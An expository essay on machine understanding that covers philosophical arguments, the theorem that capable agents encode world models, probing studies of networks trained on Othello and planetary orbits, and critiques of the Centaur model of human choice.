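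Block argued that the right behaviour is not enough for understanding, and Searle argued that even the right program is not enough. Searle's rule book can therefore be as sophisticated as anyone likes, with instructions for keeping notes on the conversation, drawing inferences, and following exactly the steps that a psychologist had discovered in Chinese speakers. Someone who holds a model-based account can welcome Block's argument, since it makes internal processing matter. But Searle's argument, if it works, also refutes any model-based account on which the right algorithm is sufficient.

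The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and perhaps the understanding belongs to the man, the rules and the notes together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and would still not understand Chinese. But Searle was assuming that the man would know about any understanding of Chinese in his head. The memorised program might have its own store of facts and opinions that he couldn't consult in English, in which case his saying that he doesn't understand Chinese wouldn't show that nothing in his head does.

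Block describes a similar case in which a tiny man who speaks only Chinese sits inside a robot and uses a manual to work out what noises a certain English speaker would make. But he warns that reactions to such cases are easy to manipulate. William Lycan pointed out that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a brain would see only particles bouncing about, and might find it absurd that these particles had anything to do with experience. Block thinks some systems made of people shuffling symbols would be intelligent, if the causal relations among their states mirrored those among a person's mental states.

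By that test, the systems reply is somewhat persuasive for a sophisticated rule book, because a note saying that the customer left without paying can change what the system later writes about the meal. The reply is barely persuasive for Block's table, since no stored sentence there ever affects another.

### Competence and knowledge of the world

Block's and Searle's arguments both depend on how readers react to an imagined machine. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a narrower result without relying on such reactions. It shows that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can extract this model from the agent's choices alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because an agent can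 sense the world and react to it, using the world itself as its best model.

In the theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with some probability P, which depends only on s and a and never changes. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A "world model" here is a list of approximate values of P, one for each combination of state, action and outcome. This definition is weaker than the one used so far, because it sets no requirement for how the agent represents or uses those values.

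The agent is a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for each goal and each history of what has happened so far, and it never chooses at random. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, so with δ = 0.1 it does at least 90% as well. If P̂ is the value extracted from its choices, then for n greater than 1

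|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, the error is at most 0.048. The bound gets tighter as the goals get deeper, even for a bad agent. An agent that did only 1% as well as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth 20,001 would give a value within 0.046 of the true one. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The relative error can still be large for very rare events.

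### Reading one probability from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot in a hallway pushes a sticky door, and each push gets it into the next room with probability 0.3. A researcher who doesn't know this number tells the robot that it may pursue either of two goals. One is to turn left and then, in ten pushes, get through at most k times. The other is to turn right and then, in ten pushes, get through more than k times. It returns to the hallway after every push. The first turn commits the robot to one goal, so the researcher learns its choice immediately. The chances of success are:

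| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 3, so the researcher estimates 3 out of 10, or 0.3, without having to see the robot touch the door. The exact match is partly luck, since any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same switch. With 100 pushes, that range would be about 0.01 wide. A robot that did 60% as well as the best possible one could switch at k = 2, because 0.38 is just over 60% of 0.62, and the researcher would then estimate 0.2.

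Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. For goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions. However, these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The researchers therefore showed that the procedure can recover a model from the behaviour of agents that have one, but they didn't test it on agents built without one.

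### Agents with only immediate goals

The result depends on the agent having goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that if all an agent's goals concern the very next state, any single probability could be anything from 0 to 1, even if the agent behaves perfectly. For example, an agent that gets one pull at either of two levers should choose the first if they pay out with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and also if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, so it only needs to know which lever is better. With a goal such as "get through at most three times in ten", the right choice depends on the size of the probability.

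Behaviour also reveals little about an agent's knowledge of the world when the agent has only one fixed goal. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a policy that picks one action for each state can carry at most 20 × log₂5, or about 46 bits of information, which is far too little to specify the world's 2,000 transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in the good regulator theorem of 1970 can be a policy that takes the same action in every state, which carries no information about the world. The theorem nonetheless has a reputation for proving that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

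### Randomised agents and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The agent now has to do more than half as well as the best possible one, so δ must be below ½. Otherwise the robot could toss a coin to decide whether to turn left or right. It would succeed at least half as often as the best agent on every one of these either-or goals, and the researcher would learn nothing. If the goals involve m attempts, the error is at most

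√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and 100 attempts, this is 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that never randomises.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. "At most three successes in ten" covers 176 different orders of success and failure, and the agent has to count all of them as acceptable. For agents that don't randomise, a choice between two sequences is enough. The researcher could ask the robot either to get through the door once or to fail three times in a row, then repeat the question with four failures. If the robot's chance of success is 0.3, three failures are more likely than one success (0.34), but four failures are less likely (0.24). A perfect robot's answers to these two questions are enough to show that the probability is between 0.28 and 0.32.

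The theorem holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals are still about the hidden states, and an agent could achieve one without ever finding out. For the goals in the proof, the agent can do no better than make the right first move and then act at random until it has made enough attempts, which works only because there is no deadline. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. If the goals were about the agent's observations, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know anything about the world behind them. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, get a more modest result for hidden states. They assume that the environment can restart, so that an agent can face the same situation repeatedly,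 and they extract a model of what the agent will observe.

### What an extracted model leaves open

A policy is any rule that pairs goals and histories with actions, so it can be a lookup table. Block's machine, adapted to pushing doors, would satisfy the theorem. Its table would include entries such as "k = 2, turn right" and "k = 3, turn left", which together encode the number 0.3, and the researcher could extract it in the same way as before. So an agent can contain a world model in this sense without being intelligent. The theorem also applies equally to an agent that learned the number and one whose programmers wrote it in.

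Richens and colleagues accept most of this. They say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it has an internal representation that helps produce its behaviour, as they have done with trained networks.

Real systems may not meet the conditions either. The theorem assumes an environment whose probabilities never change, but a person who has heard a joke once will react differently the second time. Checking an agent's competence is also hard. The proof needs only a small set of goals, but the evaluator has to compare the agent with the best possible one, whose performance depends on the same probabilities she is trying to find. The theorem can also miss an excellent model if the agent plans so badly that its choices don't reveal it.

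A model of this kind may also leave out causes. Suppose a light and a siren always come on together when the robot presses a button. The robot can plan perfectly with that fact alone, whether the light triggers the siren or the other way round. The difference matters only if someone changes the environment, for example by unscrewing the bulb. Richens and Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. An evaluator who wants to know whether a machine could say what would happen if things were different will therefore learn more by changing its environment than by giving it more goals in the same one.

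## Can a machine predict accurately without finding the law underneath?

The theorem on general agents shows that a capable agent's choices encode a model of its world, but not whether the agent uses that model. For most real tasks, nobody can check this because nobody knows exactly what the right model would be. Researchers therefore train networks on small domains whose structure they already know, such as a board game or a simulated solar system, and look for that structure in what the networks have learned.

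### A game board and a street map

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can change many squares, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

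In 2022 and 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves alone, without the rules or a picture of the board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe the results in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The network almost always produced legal moves, even after an opening that the researchers had excluded from training, along with the quarter of all possible games that begin with it. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity so that a black disc registered as white, the network's moves became legal for the altered board and not for the real one. Freeborn points out that this worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't simply have been recalling games. It had a world model in the full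 sense, because it used its representation of the board to choose its moves.

A year later, Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported nearly the opposite for a network trained on taxi routes in New York. The network predicted the next turn very well, but its routes implied a physically impossible street map.

### From Kepler's job to Newton's

Vafa's group then turned to planetary motion. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets travel in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that could predict planets' positions had also learned Newton's force law.

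They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one out as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the design behind most language models, to predict the next position. It predicted extremely well on solar systems it had never seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet doesn't move, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

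To find out how the network made these predictions, the researchers looked at how it learned something new. Many different rules fit any small set of examples, so a learner has to favour some over others. This preference is called its inductive bias. A physicist who knows Newton's laws needs only a few measurements of a new quantity to guess how it depends on mass, distance and speed. A network that had learned the same laws should also favour rules that use those variables.

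### The inductive bias probe

The method is easiest to follow in the simplest domain that Vafa and colleagues tried, a row of five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and moves right, moves left or stays put. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers first train a network to continue such sequences, and then test it as follows:

1. They give each of the five positions a label, 0 or 1, at random.
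2. They take 100 sequences, label each according to where the walker ends up, and train a copy of the network a little further on these examples.
3. They record which labels this copy gives to sequences outside the 100.
4. They repeat the process with fresh random labels and a fresh copy, 100 times in all.
5. They compare pairs of sequences across all the copies. Two sequences that end at the same position should get the same label every time, and two that end at different positions should often get different ones.

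The researchers measure only whether the network's guesses are organised around positions. They don't look inside the network, unlike in the probe studies described earlier. There is often no single right answer, because the examples may leave out a position.

The transformer's preferred next step in the five-position world was always legal. But on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. The LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so not all networks that learn by predicting sequences share this weakness.

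On Othello, the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, and it scored 0.70 and 0.62. It was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one of their networks to reproduce the whole board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Apparently the network had kept little more information about the board than its original training required. Li's interventions don't contradict this, since they tested the board representation only on the choice of legal moves.

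However, the Othello scores are hard to interpret. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, better overall than the one trained on Othello games. Yet when the researchers taught both networks to predict whether black or white had more discs, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one only 75%. The trained network had carried over something about the board that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues report a strong correlation between probe scores and performance on new tasks, but they don't say whether it is positive or negative, and in this comparison the network with the better probe scores did worse on the new task.

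### A law of gravity with no distance in it

For the orbits, the researchers replaced the five positions with the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics, which are the masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its star. They made up 100 new quantities, each a simple weighted sum of these, and trained a copy of the transformer on 100 examples of each. They compared it with an "oracle", a simple model given the true Newtonian quantities as input. The transformer gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

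They then tried force itself. Newton's law says that the force between a planet of mass m and a star of mass M at distance r is

F = GmM / r²,

where G is a constant. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The researchers also trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's predictions. One of the formulas it returned was

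F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

where m₁ is one of the two masses. There is no distance in this formula, so moving a planet twice as far from its star would leave the force unchanged. By Newton's law the force would fall to a quarter. In an easier version with two bodies of similar mass, the formula was m₁/eʳ, which does at least weaken with distance. Going from distance 1 to distance 2, it falls to 37%.

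The search returned a different wrong formula for each of five samples, whereas the oracle's predictions gave Newton's law all five times, so the network hadn't found Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which is more than the evidence supports. The five samples were random draws from one set of test cases, so if the network used different laws for different solar systems, each draw would contain about the same mixture. More likely, its predictions didn't follow any short formula, and the search found a different poor fit each time.

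The researchers also gave a small version of the task to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's whole path and ten of the 450 force values, but the prompt didn't label the values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models were trained on a great deal of physics text and have since been replaced by newer ones. Their results still illustrate how a system can have a law available in words but fail to apply it when nobody mentions that the law is relevant.

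### Why an orbit doesn't reveal the force

It may seem strange that a network could be so right about orbits and so wrong about the force that shapes them. But dividing Newton's force by the planet's mass gives its acceleration:

a = F / m = GM / r².

The planet's mass cancels out when we calculate its acceleration, so two planets that start from the same place with the same velocity follow the same orbit, even if one is 10,000 times heavier and the force on it is 10,000 times greater. The planets in the simulations varied in mass by this factor, so the network could not have inferred the forces from any record of their positions, however long.

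Vafa and colleagues allowed for this. In the solar system test, they scaled the forces so that the largest force on each planet was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from every orbit. The network then only had to work out how the force changes with distance, and it still failed.

Even that isn't needed to predict an orbit. Kepler's ellipse is

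r = p / (1 + e cos θ),

where θ is the planet's angle from its closest point to the star, p sets the size of the orbit and e says how stretched it is. With p = 1.5 and e = 0.5, the planet comes as close as 1 and goes as far out as 3. Kepler also found that a line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Together these two rules give the planet's position on any date. The force is nine times stronger at the closest point than at the farthest, but nobody has to know this to use the rules.

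Predicting a planet's position takes even less computation if the record of its first orbit is used as a lookup table for all the later ones. This works because the simulated planets didn't disturb one another, so each one kept repeating the same orbit.

### The same kind of network with a shorter memory

Predicting orbits accurately therefore doesn't require Newton's law, but a network that does so might still have learned it. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the earlier network hadn't, and made three changes.

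The first concerned how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and the network started with a random list of numbers for each bin. The lists for neighbouring bins were therefore initially no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that doesn't represent distances reliably is unlikely to compute 1/r², so Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

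This caused small errors to build up until the predicted planet fell into the star or flew off to infinity. The second change was to add random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

The third change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network receives. With 100 positions, the network predicted well, and probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the two latest positions, probes could read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Lengths in between gave a gradual shift between the two. Liu and colleagues call the first solution Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

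### Why two positions are enough

Newton's law is second-order, which means that it fixes a planet's acceleration, the rate at which its velocity changes. Anyone who knows the planet's position, its velocity and the force law can work out where it goes next, and its earlier history adds nothing. Two positions a short time apart supply both the position and, roughly, the velocity. If Δt is the time between observations, then

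next ≈ 2 × now − before + a × Δt².

A planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0), in units where GM = 1. It was at (0.980, −0.199) one time step ago, with Δt = 0.2, and is now at (1, 0). If nothing pulled on it, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The star's gravity gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the centre, which shifts it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04. The predicted position is therefore (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

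A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so a network given only two has to compute the pull, or something equivalent.

But two positions are enough only because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. In the earlier simulations, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. If the star in the example were twice as heavy, the planet's next position would be about (0.940, 0.199), but a network couldn't infer this from the first two positions. It would need a third to work out the star's mass. Cutting the context to two positions would therefore not have worked for the original network on its original data.

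The evidence for a Newtonian solution is also weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. The equation above can be rearranged as

a ≈ (next − 2 × now + before) / Δt².

The acceleration is a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output. A linear probe, which computes weighted sums, could recover it from any network whose activity contains those three positions, whether or not the network computes a force to get its answer. Researchers could help settle this with a causal intervention, changing the part of the activity that seems to encode the force and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes to match. Liu and colleagues used probes but no such intervention. They also didn't run the inductive bias probe, so it remains unclear whether their network would learn about forces from a few examples.

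### What to blame

The second study shows that the first failure wasn't an inevitable result of using transformers or training them to predict. The first network also had enough data, with 20 billion pieces. The bins caused the failure at least partly.

Both networks were trained to predict accurately, and the one with 100 past positions made better predictions than the one with two, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The more accurate network had learned Kepler's solution. Liu and colleagues got Newton's by limiting the network to two past positions, and they chose that limit because they already knew that Newton's law is second-order. A scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't have that knowledge.

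The test itself may partly explain the failure. The inductive bias probe compares a network with one proposed world model at a time. Given the star's mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa. A Keplerian network would therefore have much of the same information as a Newtonian one in a different form, but might still fail a test designed around position and velocity. The ellipse is the true shape of the orbit, unlike a surface correlation such as the grass behind a cow, though it doesn't explain why the orbit has that shape. A network that didn't find Newton's law could therefore have learned Kepler's ellipses or only a lookup table.

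If a comet knocked a planet off course, a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep mixing the old orbit with the new one for some time, while a network that computes the gravitational pull would need only two new positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the underlying law would handle unfamiliar cases like this better.

### Three tiers of understanding

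To make sense of such mixed results, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz deny that there is a single yes-or-no answer and instead distinguish three tiers of understanding, based on what researchers find inside a network.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, where one internal feature responds to the same thing under many descriptions. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model produced text claiming to be the bridge. The next tier is understanding the state of the world, where a network connects features into facts and updates them as things change, as the Othello network does with its board. The top tier is principled understanding, where a compact circuit replaces many separate facts. The main example is a small network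 that learned a form of arithmetic. By this standard, the Othello network reaches the middle tier, and the first orbit network lacks principled understanding of gravity.

Beckmann and Queloz add that a single model usually contains a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run side by side. The Othello network also has crude rules of thumb, including some that favour edge squares late in the game. In language models, researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms can override it. Such a model is less likely to accept a valid argument if the conclusion is implausible, such as "some apples are institutions".

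The tiers depend on claims about what a network's internal parts do, so experiments that alter those parts can provide evidence against those claims. If altering the board representation had left the Othello network's moves unchanged, the case for the middle tier would have failed. The case would also be weaker if the representation helped only with legal moves and not with other questions about the same board, because "understanding the state of the world" would then be an overstatement. The improvement from 75% to 96% at judging who has more discs suggests that the representation is useful for more than legal moves.

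The motley mix is harder to test, because researchers could attribute any failure to a bad mechanism overriding a good one. To support that explanation, they would have to find the good mechanism, disable its competitors and show that the failures stop. If the failures continued, the explanation would be wrong.

### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn starts from what understanding requires rather than what researchers have found inside networks. On this account, a system understands some property of a target if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions. Understanding comes in degrees, so a network can have some understanding without having as much as Newton did.

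According to the fractured understanding hypothesis, neural networks often do understand in this sense, but typically in fragments that are each reliable only in their own area. Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can fit its data with a patchwork as easily as with a single rule. Training proceeds by small improvements, which tend to reach a patchwork first. Once the patchwork predicts well, there is little pressure to replace it. In practice, this makes a network's success in one area weak evidence that it will succeed in another. Its accuracy for planets close to a star is a reason to trust it for distant ones if one law governs all its predictions, but may not be if it relies on a patchwork.

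A single rule can also replace the fragments. Freeborn expects this when the domain has a simple regularity that the network can represent, and when something favours simplicity, such as a penalty on large weights or a structure built in by the designers. One of Freeborn's experiments used Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, the data Kepler used. A network that learned to predict positions in the sky directly from dates fitted the observations but gave no orbit. A second version had Kepler's geometry built in and only had to find the orbit's parameters. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, and correctly put the length of Mars's year at 687 days.

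Because the hypothesis describes a tendency, one unified network can't refute it. There would be strong evidence against it if networks regularly learned a single rule without any of the helpful conditions, or stayed fragmented when all of them were present. The Keplerian network is a possible counterexample. It wasn't given the fact that orbits are ellipses, yet probes could read the dimensions of an ellipse from its activity across many orbits. Freeborn could reply that the ordinary coordinates and the added noise were helpful conditions too. That may be right, but the hypothesis will explain very little if its defenders identify the helpful conditions only after a network has succeeded.

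The five wrong laws of gravity are weaker evidence for fragments than they look, because random samples can't show where one fragment ends and another begins. A more informative test would sort the cases first, for example into close and distant planets or light and heavy stars, and then look for a formula in each group. If each group had its own formula, and the same formula turned up again on new cases, the network would have fragments in Freeborn's sense. If the formulas kept changing within every group, the network would simply be bad at predicting forces.

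## Does a machine that predicts human choices understand people?

Researchers can check a network trained on orbits against Newton's law. Nobody knows of a comparable law for people, so a network that predicts human behaviour is harder to assess. Much of the recent argument is about a network called Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, say it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

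### Building Centaur

Binz's team started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. Each text starts with the instructions, then gives, for each trial in order, what the person saw, which button they pressed and what happened next.

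The team then fine-tuned Llama on these sessions, which means they trained it further. Training raised the probability that the network gave to each button the person actually pressed, and ignored its errors on the rest of the text. The original weights stayed as they were, and the team added a small correction to each layer. Where Llama computes XW from an input X and weights W, Centaur computes

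XW + αXL₁L₂,

where α sets the strength of the correction and L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables of new weights. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W holds 64 million weights, while L₁ (8,000 by 8) and L₂ (8 by 8,000) hold 128,000 between them. The new weights add only 0.15% to the size of the model.

### How well it predicts

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. If p is 0.8 the score is 0.22, and if p is 0.2 it is 1.61, so lower is better. Giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

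They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with 14 existing cognitive and statistical models. One of these, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, describes how people learn which of two slot machines to play. It keeps a value V for each machine and updates it after every pull:

V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α is now the speed of learning. If α is 0.5 and V starts at 0.5, a win raises V to 0.75 and a loss after that lowers it to 0.375. The rule predicts that people will usually choose the machine with the higher value.

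The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama. This is roughly as if Centaur had given each actual choice a probability of 64% and the cognitive models had given it 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

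The comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage, however. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, whereas this comparison used the same settings for everyone. Centaur could pick up a person's habits from earlier in the session. The comparison also left out cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R, which simulate several mental processes within one system. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) consider this a serious omission.

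Binz and colleagues also tried Centaur on tasks that differed from its training data:

| Change | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task retold with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, when training had two or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems, when training had none | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The team concluded that Centaur captures human behaviour across many domains, and they call it a foundation model of human cognition. They don't claim to have a theory of the mind, and say the next step should be to turn Centaur into one.

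Critics say that Centaur fails outside its training data, that it succeeds by a process unlike a human one, and that it gives scientists no explanation. People often confuse these criticisms, but more tests of Centaur's behaviour could settle only the first.

### Failures outside the training data

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory. It recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. They also got it to respond in one millisecond in a reaction-time test, O'Grady reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (*Science*, 2025). No person can press a button that fast. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Binz's team never put the model through severe tests.

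Binz's team had tested response times differently. People generally take longer to choose when they are less sure, so the team used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long the person took. A statistical model based on this uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in nearly four million response times, compared with 77% for one based on the cognitive models. But these times came from experiments in Centaur's training collection, so the result doesn't address Bowers's point about what happens outside that collection.

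A harder test is to have Centaur simulate a participant through a whole experiment. The earlier choices in its input are then its own, whereas when it predicts a person's next choice, they are that person's. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for the first 50 of 100 trials, then the other does, and a person switches once, after trial 55. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a participant simulated with that rule never switches.

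Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. They used two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time and swapped the odds halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices of a Rescorla–Wagner simulation better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. Because the choices were simulated, this part of the study didn't compare Centaur directly with people.

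They did use human data for the horizon task, in which people know whether they have one or six free choices between two machines. With six choices left, people explore more at first and then settle on the better machine. Centaur didn't reproduce this pattern. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur alone on the same task and reported that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Centaur could match people's average earnings even if it timed its choices differently, but the results on exploration are harder to reconcile.

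Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data. Participants work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur made many more errors than people did, and a specialised model was better at both predicting and imitating people's choices.

These results suggest that Centaur works on some new tasks and not others. More experiments could show more precisely which tasks it works on. Its project page, also called *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, offers a hint by recommending that new experiments be described in terms of button presses where possible, because most of the training experiments were written that way.

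### Choices without instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all. They chose the four tasks on which it predicted people best and changed the input in three ways. The first version deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial. The second replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained. The third kept only the person's choices, as a string such as J, J, I, J.

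Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the string of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But it did better with the original text than with any altered version, so the missing material made some difference.

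The misleading order is weaker evidence than it looks. If the instructions say to press J every time and the record shows the person pressing I on the second trial, a sensible forecaster would conclude that the person isn't following them. Centaur may have ignored the order, or it may have used the order and then inferred from the record that the participant was ignoring it. Liu and Ding could separate these possibilities by looking only at the first choice, before there is any record, or by letting Centaur play alone under the same order.

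The string of choices is more revealing because it contains no information about the task. Xie and Zhu report a similar result in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no task, but did worse than those models on some tasks when they removed the earlier choices. In two experiments, Binz's team had also asked Centaur to predict each response separately. It only matched the cognitive models, so its advantage in those experiments seems to have come from the person's earlier responses.

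People do repeat themselves, so this is a legitimate basis for Centaur's predictions. But it is a regularity like a commuter's habit of taking the 8:10 train, which predicts her behavior well until the line closes. On an ability-based account, Centaur has a real but narrow ability to forecast a person's next choice from their earlier ones.

Binz's team didn't respond to questions about Liu and Ding's results in time for Live Science's article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In it, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says four tasks aren't enough to refute the broader programme but do shift the burden of proof.

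### A different process behind the same answers

Matching human behaviour can't establish that a model shares the process behind it, although a mismatch can be evidence that it doesn't. Suppose Binz's team retrained Centaur on memory experiments until it recalled about seven digits, as people do. People forget the eighth digit because their memory is limited, but Centaur would still have every digit in its input and might just have learned to get the eighth one wrong. Bowers compares this to an analogue and a digital clock, which show the same time using different mechanisms.

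Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, describe the opposite assumption as the "ascription fallacy": a machine gives human-like answers, so people credit it with the process that produces those answers in humans. Their main example is the spaceship task from the table above. A player chooses between two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player chooses an alien who may hand over treasure. If the red planet is currently worth 0.8 and the blue one 0.3, the rocket that usually goes to red is worth

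0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65,

and the other is worth 0.45. Psychologists think that people combine this kind of planning with a simpler tendency to repeat whatever was rewarded. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, produced a similar mixture of the two patterns.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that other systems can match people on this task without working as people do. They tested five general-purpose language models that had no training on Centaur's data. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far behind Centaur's 0.51. However, they also received a file listing which choices would pay off on the current trial, which the human players couldn't know. When the researchers withheld that information from two of the models, their scores worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, close to guessing. The experiment shows that a system can come close to human choices while solving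 a different problem from the one people face, but it doesn't show that Centaur's result is easy to reproduce.

They then graded Centaur against four features of human thinking on this task:

1. It updates its estimates after each outcome (weight 1/3).
2. It plans using the odds of reaching each planet (1/3).
3. It keeps information in mind between the first choice and the reward (1/6).
4. Its memory has a limited capacity (1/6).

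They gave Centaur credit only for keeping information in mind, which makes its structural score 0.17. It got 0.37 for the range of its abilities and 0.96 for matching human performance. Structure counts for half the total, so its overall "cognitive plausibility" is

0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42.

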